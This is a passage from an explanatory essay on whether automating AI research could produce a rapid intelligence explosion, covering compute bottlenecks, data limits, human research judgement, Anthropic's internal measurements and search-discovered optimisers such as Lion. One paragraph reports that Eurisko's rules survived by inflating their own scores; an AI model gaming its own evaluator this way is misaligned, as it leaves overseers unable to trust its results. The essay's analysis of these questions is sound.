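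If they are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries came from running a few old discoveries at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the difference from their figures. Training became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 when measured along the path that companies took, with more chips every year. It became 155 times more efficient for a training run that stayed at 10^18 operations, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Ho would correct estimates of r downwards because of this gap.

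The size of this effect is very uncertain. The largest runs in these experiments used about 10^17 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 2×10^23, about a million times further. When they made the difference in slope between the two curves a quarter smaller or larger, their estimate of the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They may also have missed some algorithms of this kind. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, give a constant twofold saving, but Forethought points to two studies that found savings of 7 and 20 times, growing with scale.

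Even a large effect would not rule out an explosion. Larger training runs might make new groups of algorithms worth finding, and it is hard to tell from past progress how many there are. An explosion that began after several more years of building data centres could start with many unexplored ideas and the chips to test them. Its date would still depend on hardware.

### Whether small experiments are enough

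Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments, and better software lets them run more on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion, and the limit on the speed-up would rise. This holds only if small experiments are informative enough. If a useful experiment has to take up, say, 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only a hundred at once, however good its software is. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise treats whether advances carry over from small models to large ones as central to the dispute.

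Small experiments have a mixed record as guides to large training runs. A researcher with a very small budget could have discovered that the Transformer was better than the LSTM, because a sixfold saving is hard to miss, but could not have known how much better it would become. Small experiments also misled researchers about how to divide a training budget between model size and data. The 2020 rule for doing so came partly from models that were too small, and researchers followed it in runs where it wasted most of the money.

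Davidson also argues that if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it would already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments of that size can be run than ten years ago, yet software has kept improving. The results on scale weaken this argument, because measured progress could have continued as long as the runs kept growing, even if discoveries became rarer. The number of researchers also rose over the same period, and if the extra people made up for having fewer large experiments, that would support Davidson, because labour would have replaced computing power.

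A company with plenty of automated researchers could also choose to improve software for a training run small enough that it would have enough computing power for many full-sized experiments. It would give up any gains that appear only at larger scale.

The estimates from other industries are a poor guide. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They tend to show weaker bottlenecks over decades than over a year or so, because firms have time to reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and fast automated researchers might reorganise within weeks. They also cover changes in the number of workers but not in how clever the workers are. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if everyone at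 a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this largely on his intuition about how fast progress could be with unlimited brilliant researchers and today's chips. He thinks a ceiling below 10 times the present pace is implausible, but accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower one. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow a hundred-thousandfold within a year on fixed hardware. Ho's 15% for a similarly extreme improvement falls within that range, so the two sides disagree less about the likelihood of the most dramatic outcome than their arguments suggest.

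### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), try to estimate the effect of extra labour by imagining a company with much less of it. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total amount of computing power but only a week to use it, and its 800 employees are no better than NormalCorp's median employee. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved.

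AutomatedCorp has the same computing power as NormalCorp and SlowCorp, but it has 50 years, and its 200,000 employees are all world-class. It represents a company whose automated researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp makes research at least ten times slower, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should make it at least ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times faster. By this argument, anyone who expects automation to make little difference should also expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, which few people would believe.

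The production function shows how someone could believe that cutting labour would slow research greatly without believing that adding labour would speed it up greatly. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 25 times slower, while multiplying it by a hundred makes research only about 4 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland compare a version of this objection to a wheat field that would produce far less with a hundredth of its water but little more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research happens to be at such a point, because the computing power used in it grew more than ten-million-fold in twelve years and remained useful throughout. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that faster thinking would not help them, but they would be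 wrong, since human researchers make faster progress with those chips.

The aliens example is a good argument against the view that the present balance of people and chips must be close to a limit. The growth in computing power is a weaker argument, because companies had twelve years to adapt to it. SlowCorp would lose its labour at once, while still using methods designed for a company with plenty of researchers. A company that had always been short of people would have automated more of its experiments and might do much better. If it did, the tenfold gap the argument starts from would be smaller.

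### The data limit

Even with enough chips, a lack of training data could limit progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that after 2028 the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for a model that is better than they are.

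Companies increasingly use models to produce training data. A model attempts many maths or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the ones that pass. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because a car cannot safely make millions of mistakes on a real road.

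Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, thinks AI research is more like driving than chess. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article by the publication Transformer, he argues that much of what an automated researcher would need to know exists only in the heads of people who run large computing clusters or coordinate dozens of research projects. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, gathering enough data for a first attempt would take months, and the attempt would then fail. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says there is a shortage of experts to design them. His team needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire.

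Davidson replies in the same article that people need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a more efficient learning algorithm must exist, and automated researchers might find it. A model that used it could practise mostly in simulation and would need only a little real-world data to confirm that the skill carried over. But the example of the teenager shows only that such an algorithm is possible. Finding it may take the kind of new approach that Reed expects automated researchers to be worst at devising.

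Data seems to be a weaker limit on improving algorithms than on medicine or law. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved, so it produces its own data. Small experiments provide this feedback using little computing power. Learning which ideas will hold up in the largest runs is much harder, because a company completes only a few such runs a year and each one uses an enormous number of chips. Data at that scale is scarce largely because computing power is limited.

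A data limit could make the speed-up uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop could improve narrow capabilities quickly, while broad ones improved more slowly because they depend on real-world experience.

### Dividing the work among a million agents

More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different things at the same time and then combine the results. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models handle this constraint badly. The exponent λ in the growth equation accounts for duplicated work, but it still allows progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough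 researchers. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting on the next.

Some steps in AI research must happen in sequence. Each stage of a training run starts from the result of the previous stage, and more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making each one much shorter. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. The researchers must also divide up the problems, avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results, which may be difficult for a million of them.

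Trammell's model limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together. This technology includes faster chips, better simulators and software for coordinating teams of agents. If it improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the standard results still hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the software the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only exponentially, automation may increase the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Estimates of r cannot be used to tell which case applies, because they come from a period when researchers were scarce and coordination probably was not the main limit.

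Automated researchers can share what they know directly, and Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. They could also become cleverer instead of more numerous, which would avoid much of the coordination problem. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

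He still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, so his argument is mainly about its timing and speed. The three-month training run is the most concrete of these limits. Companies can partly avoid it by training an existing model further instead of starting again, though nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

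Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and experiments would now teach them more. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how far each team gets in a fixed time.

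A combined version would vary the number of agents and the computing power for experiments separately. If extra agents stopped helping on a small computing budget but kept helping on a large one, computing power would be the limit, and the results would give an estimate of ρ. If extra agents stopped helping at the same point on every budget, the limit would more likely be coordination. The number of agents would have to vary enormously. With ten times the labour, ρ values of −0.4 and −0.1 imply speed-ups of 2.4 and 3.0 times, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, they imply speed-ups of 4.9 and 18 times. No company could hire a thousand times as many people for a month, but it could run a thousand times as many agents on a small enough problem.

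The experimenters would then have to try the best discoveries in much larger training runs. If most of them still worked, small experiments would be a good substitute for large ones and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be the better guide; otherwise, their second would be. This step needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which Ho and Whitfill note very few organisations have. In the meantime, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Those figures could replace the one-third figure that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

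## The case that human judgement would remain the limit

A company could have enough chips to run a million automated researchers and still waste most of that computing power if it couldn't tell which experiments were worth running. People who think human judgement would remain the limit accept that AI agents are very good at improving a metric that somebody has chosen for them. They doubt that AI systems can choose the metric themselves, or come up with the rare ideas that change what a whole field is trying to do.

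### Searching within limits that people have set

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes between solving a problem within a frame and changing the frame. A frame is the set of concepts available, the kinds of solution allowed and the test of success. Someone who asks an agent to speed up a sorting program has supplied all three. The agent can try thousands of programs, using a timer and some correctness checks as its evaluator, which is the test or score used to judge whether a candidate is better. Inventing the concept of entropy required changing the frame, and whoever did it had no ready-made frame or evaluator to work with.

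Cao and Yang think two gaps separate current AI from systems that could change the frame. The "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing a new concept and keeping it for later use, instead of recombining old ones. They define a useful new concept by two conditions. It must save more than it costs across a family of tasks:

length of the concept's definition + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it

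It must also let the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before with the same search budget. A new function that takes 200 lines to define and shortens each of ten programs from 100 lines to 30 would meet the first condition, because the total falls from 1,000 lines to 500. If it shortened only one program, the total would rise from 100 lines to 230.

Machines can already do a limited version of this. A system called DreamCoder solves programming tasks, picks out fragments of code that recur, and stores them as functions for later tasks. But people supplied its programming language, its tasks and its evaluator.

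The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of knowing which new concepts to keep. Sometimes a test exists but is slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In harder cases nobody has a test, because the concept will be useful for problems that people cannot yet state, so a system might invent the right concept and then discard it.

Letting a system write its own tests has gone wrong before. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some rules survived by inflating their own scores. His previous program, AM, had seemed to invent mathematical concepts. Lenat later attributed much of AM's success to the way he had encoded the problem, because random changes to its programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

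Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of the frame they can change.

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers within a fixed frame, with no loop for testing and improving its answers | Ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | Proposes, tests and improves candidates against a fixed evaluator | Coding agents with tests |
| L2 | Also builds reusable concepts or research plans, within a domain and evaluator that people supply | DreamCoder, "AI scientist" systems |
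| L3 | Invents concepts, and changes its own tests to suit them | None |

They accept that L0 and L1 systems have discovered new algorithms and made scientific findings. But they think those discoveries came in areas where checking is easy and automatic, and that bigger models or longer searches would not necessarily lead to L3.

The ranking is a classification, not an experiment, and Cao and Yang call their framework mainly diagnostic and conceptual. It also sets a very high standard for L3 work. Most human researchers spend their careers improving results within a frame that somebody else invented, and few ever add a concept as useful as entropy. If AI systems did everything except L3 work, people would still be needed, but perhaps very few of them. How much that would limit the pace of AI progress depends on how often AI research needs L3 ideas.

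### Hunches and lucky finds

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, thinks that even everyday AI research depends on judgement. He argued this in 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, to explain why he doubted AI 2027, a scenario in which automation makes AI research a hundred times faster or more. He says researchers explore the data, build up intuitions and sometimes launch an expensive training run on little more than a feeling, while automated systems run quick cycles of trial and error against narrow signals, such as prediction error or a test score. He agrees that these cycles make models a bit better, but doubts they would have led anyone to attempt GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning enough to get o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

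Lambert's own example is a small set of synthetic training data for Tülu 3. The team made it to teach the model to follow instructions, but it also improved the model's maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by optimising for a score. The example is fairly weak, because an agent that tested every data set on every benchmark would have found the same effect, perhaps sooner. GPT-3 is a better example, because nobody could test a training run of that size cheaply, so somebody had to believe it would work before trying it.

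A reader who expects a fast explosion replied in the comments that AI 2027 already incorporates much of this argument. In that scenario, automating all the coding speeds research up only about fivefold. The larger gains come later, from AI that beats people at research as a whole, including the messy work with data. So the two sides disagree about how long it would take to get from an excellent AI coder to an excellent AI researcher. The scenario's estimate is about five years of research at the unaided human pace, and Lambert presumably thinks it would take much longer.

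Lambert also predicted that AI would keep improving without an obvious acceleration. That now looks wrong for at least one company, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts recent progress there at about twice its earlier speed. His distinction between hunches and narrow signals could nevertheless be right if research can go twice as fast while people still supply the hunches.

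### What the "self" in self-improvement is

"Recursive self-improvement" suggests one system that makes itself better. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what that "self" is. A model can rewrite its own training code, but the results also depend on which tasks developers train it on and how they score its answers. Each automated loop replaces a person's judgement with some signal, and the loop can be only as good as that signal. If people choose the signal, they are part of what improves the model.

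Much of the recent progress in coding and maths came from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio argues that success at such tasks, including writing the code for the next model, does not show that a model can do everything else needed to improve itself. He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone too near its own speaker. Copies of one model have the same training, so without new input they may converge on the same tasks and ideas. He cites a study in which agents tackled the questions behind unpublished research papers and built working experiments, but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

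The comparison with a microphone seems to fit how agents choose problems better than how they test ideas. An experiment can show that the agent running it was wrong, while a speaker and a microphone add nothing new to the sound. The risk is that a million copies of an agent all run valid experiments on much the same question.

Models are also no longer limited to work that a program can mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, from graphic design to planning research projects, and held them to the same standards as people. The best two models scored 65% on average. They could not replace the staff, but they did far better than one would expect of systems that were good only at checkable answers. An average over such varied work does not show how well the models planned research.

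### How a small human share limits the whole

Suppose AI takes over everything except the judgement. Amdahl's law gives the most that this could speed up the whole. Let h be the share of the original time taken by work that stays human, and let s be the speed-up in everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people spend 10 days of a 100-day project choosing experiments and interpreting results, and coding and testing take the other 90. If AI does the coding and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 10 days. So if a tenth of the work is left to people, research can go at most 10 times faster.

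| Share that stays human | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once agents are fast, speeding them up further achieves little, and most of the remaining gain comes from reducing the human share. At a 5% human share, the ceiling is 20 times, which matches the increase in human effort that Davidson and Eth expected on the last 5% of tasks. A company would reach that ceiling only if its people were all good at the remaining work and could divide it up. Someone who spent ten years writing fast code for chips may not be good at deciding what to research next.

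If the human share stayed at 10%, better software could make research at most ten times as fast as before. That would fit a year of research into about five weeks, but the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion would stall at that speed. The sceptics' case therefore depends on whether the human share stops shrinking at some point, not just on how large it is today.

### Code review at Anthropic

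Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run into this effect with code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and not their quality. But people had to review all that code, and human review became a new bottleneck.

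If an engineer in 2024 spent a fifth of the week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take more than a week and a half every week. The engineer would have to review faster, review less or let the code pile up.

Other work at the company has the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, employees build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Hiring managers also put more weight on judgement than on technical expertise.

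Anthropic has also automated part of the reviewing, using a Claude reviewer to check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That would help, but someone else would still have to find the other two-thirds.

Human review of code limits the pace only while a company requires it. A company in a hurry could merge code that nobody had read, which would remove the human bottleneck without any improvement in AI's judgement. The company would be taking more risk, including the risk of losing a safeguard. But no one can do research without deciding which problem to work on.

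### Anthropic's test of research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

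The judge preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

Neither set is a fair sample of research. Anthropic chose the moments in the first set because the human's move had been poor, so 51% does not mean Opus 4.5 was as good as a researcher. It chose moments for the second set when the human had done well. A model that proposed the same strong move would presumably not have counted as better, so 20% does not mean the models gave bad advice the other 80% of the time.

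By a rough calculation, a model that won 64% of the detour moments and 20% of the strong ones would win half of all moments only if about two-thirds of them were detours. If one in ten were a detour, it would win about 24%. Few working researchers can be on a detour two-thirds of the time, so on this evidence the people still chose better overall. The calculation leaves out the ordinary moments in between, which may be most of them.

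The judge's hindsight causes another difficulty. In the first set, the judge had evidence that the researcher's detour had wasted time, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which only had to look sensible. This favours the model. In the second set, the judge had evidence that the human's move had worked, which favours the human. Anthropic included the second set as a check on bias in the judge, and the low score shows that the judge was not simply picking whatever another Claude had written, but this check does not remove the effect of hindsight.

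The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With 129 cases, a 13-point gain is a little more than chance would usually produce. Newer models might also have become better at writing text that a Claude judge rates highly. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison of models and people, and calls the result an early signal.

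All of these decisions came in the middle of an investigation, after somebody had already decided that the crash was worth investigating. The test measures whether a model can avoid wasting an afternoon, which matters a good deal in research, but not whether it would have chosen to pursue the Transformer before anyone knew it would work.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At the next levels, AI first assists people and then collaborates with them. At AL4, "AI leads", meaning a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. At AL5, AI works entirely on its own.

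In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. More than 90% of the work had reached the level of collaboration or higher, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and another Claude model assigned the level.

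The figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is very fast. But under the definition of "AI leads", a person still sets the direction and supervises, so the figure could reach 100% with human judgement still the limit on every project. Only work at AL5 would count against the sceptics, and there was none. The figure also covers only work that left a written record, and a person's idea may leave none until it becomes a task for Claude.

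*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates these levels and estimates that an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will arrive in late 2027. The extrapolation holds only if the last step, from leading the work to doing it alone, follows the same trend as the earlier ones. The sceptics deny that it will, and the data cannot yet settle the question.

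### Whether small improvements are enough

Anthropic replies to the sceptics that AI research seldom depends on great ideas. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never developed good research judgement, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions, and each could steer far more work. Anthropic concludes that progress would still compound.

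The evidence on past progress is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues traced a large share of the gains to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which supports the sceptics. But most of the benefit came from years of scaling up those two ideas, which is the kind of work Anthropic has in mind. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model recipes, and people improve data mostly through many small experiments. If future progress follows the pattern they found, automation could achieve a lot without another breakthrough like the Transformer.

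But "compound" may be too strong a word. If setting directions takes 5% of the work and stays human, research can become at most 20 times faster. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep falling, to 2.5% and then to 1.25%, and each halving doubles the maximum speedup. That would require AI to gradually take over the judgement, which Anthropic's reply had set aside. The human share could even grow. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more new ideas and tools with Claude than the company can pursue, so choosing between them has become a bigger job.

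A shortage of chips makes the choice of experiments matter more. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't simply run every experiment its agents propose and keep whatever works. It has to turn most of them down, and a poor choice can waste months of a large cluster's time.

Anthropic's second reply is that research judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then learn, like explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% fits this view. So does METR's assessment. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence it found most informative. A sceptic can also answer that the written record contains far more jokes and explanations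 of them than examples of someone choosing a research direction and learning years later whether it was right.

### What would show that judgement had been automated

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes that AI research would be fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary. She also describes an earlier milestone, "adequacy", at which AI could make some progress without people, however slowly.

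Cotra's test measures judgement better than the milestone that Lifland and colleagues use, which is when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. A vast number of fast agents with mediocre judgement might reach that milestone. Cotra's test compares AI alone with people and AI working together, so it shows what the people still add.

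A company could test whether human judgement is still the limit without dismissing its researchers. It could give two teams the same chips for a year, one made up of people and agents and the other of agents only, and let the agents-only team choose its own problems. If that team made more than three-quarters as much progress as the mixed team, on tests that neither had picked, it would be hard to argue that human judgement was still the limit. Owen and Bye's experiment would be weaker evidence even if agents matched the human result, because people had chosen what the agents should look for.

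A cheaper test would use predictions. Agents and experienced researchers could each look at a few hundred changes that help a small model and predict which would also help a model a thousand times larger. The company would then train the larger models to check the predictions. The test would not need a judge with hindsight, and it would involve a choice that research directors have to make in practice.

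Cao and Yang want more than a system that passes these tests. They want to see it invent a concept or a standard of success that people did not supply. AM's apparent inventions turned out to owe so much to Lenat's encoding that Cao and Yang would not accept an observer's impression that a concept was new. They would accept a concept only if it proved useful across later tasks, for instance if removing it made the system worse at them. That could take a long time. The Transformer's full value became clear only after years of larger training runs. If AI systems invented something equally important, they might be directing most AI research before anyone could be sure of its value.

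## Whether search programs can find better learning algorithms

Programs were finding learning algorithms well before 2026, though always within limits that people had set. Most of them follow the same procedure:

1. Somebody defines a space of candidates, such as every formula for an update rule that uses at most ten operations.
2. A program proposes candidates, usually by making small changes to earlier ones.
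3. An evaluator scores each candidate, for instance by training a small model with it and measuring the model's errors.
4. The program keeps the best candidates, discards the rest and returns to step 2.

People or machines can supply any of these parts, so the claim that a machine discovered an algorithm can mean very different things. A program that chooses from ten good formulas will find a good one, but most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote them.

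Neural architecture search, which took off around 2016, used programs to look for better ways to connect the layers of a neural network. Experts had designed the layers, and the programs could not change how the network learned. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites comparisons in which elaborate search methods were often only slightly better than picking candidates at random. If random picks do nearly as well, the people who designed the search space must have filled it with good candidates. Redesigning the space also greatly reduced the computing power needed, and within two years comparable searches went from using hundreds of graphics chips to using one.

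### Starting from high-school mathematics

Real and colleagues wanted a search space with as little human design as possible. Each candidate was a short program in three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. It could use 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, such as addition and sine. The operations did not include derivatives, so a program that learned by gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, would have to contain its own way of calculating that direction.

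The search began with empty programs. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest program in the population. Random guessing alone would have been very inefficient. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship to data, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a method designed by hand.

In one experiment the search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter in a multilayer network contributed to an error. That is impressive for a search that makes random changes to code, but the researchers helped it a good deal. They generated the data with networks of the same type, allowed only the operations such a network needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program.

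In a less restricted experiment, the programs could use 58 operations for predicting and learning, and had to tell apart two kinds of tiny photograph. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. The best program classified 84.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, including adding noise to the input and scaling every gradient to a standard size. The search also adapted its programs to the task. Adding noise inside the network is a known remedy for having little data, and it evolved in 8 of 30 runs with 80 training examples but in none of 30 runs with 800.

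The search could not have found a modern image model, because its search space could not express convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) or any technique that needs several examples at once. Real and colleagues also had to work out by hand what the winning programs were doing and which of their constants to adjust for a new task. Everything they recognised in those programs was already in the literature. Rediscovering known techniques is weaker evidence that search can find better algorithms than discovering new ones would be, because people who know the answer can make sure that the search space contains it.

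### An update rule that developers could use

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a useful optimiser, which is another name for an update rule. They filled the first population with copies of AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, instead of empty programs. They had reason to start from AdamW, since the best of the two million random programs they tried was still much worse.

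Their search led to Lion. For each parameter w, Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients, known as momentum. When training produces a new gradient g, Lion calculates

direction = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

new w = w − s × (direction + d × w)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1. The learning rate s sets the step size, and d is a small pull towards zero that stops parameters from growing too large.

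Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradient, v, and moves each parameter in proportion to m/√v. Suppose the gradient for one parameter alternates between 3 and −1. Its average is 1 and the average of its square is 5, so Adam takes a step of about 1/√5, or 0.45 times the learning rate. Adam therefore takes shorter steps where the gradients are noisy, while Lion moves every parameter by the full learning rate. Lion needs a lower learning rate to compensate, but it saves memory by not storing v. Chen and colleagues trained one image model on 8 chips with Lion, while AdamW needed at least 16.

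Researchers arrived at those three lines by simplifying the program that won the search. After software had removed the instructions that did nothing, the program still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and two running averages. The researchers saw that the program overwrote the result of the hyperbolic cosine before using it. They deleted the arcsine and found that performance stayed the same. They also noticed that dividing a number by the square root of its square gives the number's sign. Finally, they merged the two averages into one.

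The optimiser signSGD, published in 2018, had already used the sign of the gradient, but with a different rule for momentum. Lion's new feature is that it weights past gradients one way when it chooses a direction and another way when it updates the average. When Chen and colleagues used a single weight for both, the rule did worse than AdamW. So the search contributed something that mattered, even though it started from one human-designed algorithm and ended close to another.

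In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Lion needed up to five times less computing power to train image models and up to two times less on small collections of text. On a very large collection of text, it predicted words no better than the optimiser they compared it with. They suggest that the choice of optimiser matters less when there is plenty of good data. If so, a better optimiser would help less in the most expensive training runs, which use data of this kind.

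Later comparisons gave similar results. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, compared Lion with two optimisers designed by people, AdamW and Sophia. The three performed about equally well overall. Lion used the fewest hours of chip time, Sophia had the lowest prediction error, and AdamW produced the models that did best on later tests. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) counts Lion among the widely adopted optimisers, and Google has used it for a model behind its search advertising. But AdamW was still the standard choice in 2025. Lion, the best-known update rule found by a search program, is a respectable alternative to AdamW, but it has not changed the pace of AI progress.

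Some evidence suggests that Lion was more than a lucky find. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that also arrived at updates based on the sign of the gradient, though it kept some parts of Adam. The search tested candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, so its result may not hold for longer ones.

### A learning rule that is itself a neural network

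DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game. The rule is a neural network that nobody can write as a short formula, whereas people could read Lion once they had tidied it up.

Under most human-designed rules of this kind, the agent predicts particular quantities, such as how many points an action will eventually bring, and uses the predictions to play better. Researchers took years to work out which quantities are useful. In DiscoRL, the agent also makes predictions that nobody has given a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

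Many agents play, each in its own game, and all of them learn through the same meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The system calculates what small change to the meta-network would have led the agents to higher scores, makes that change and repeats the process. This is more efficient than the random changes behind AutoML-Zero and Lion, because each change is calculated to raise scores. It may also limit the search to a narrower range of rules, since the rule can improve only through a long series of small steps. Researchers can then use the finished rule to train new agents.

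Oh and colleagues trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games and tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all three collections. They then tested both on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that neither version had been trained on. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL either beat the best existing rules or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to discover it. This matters because a search is practical only if a rule found with small agents still works for large ones.

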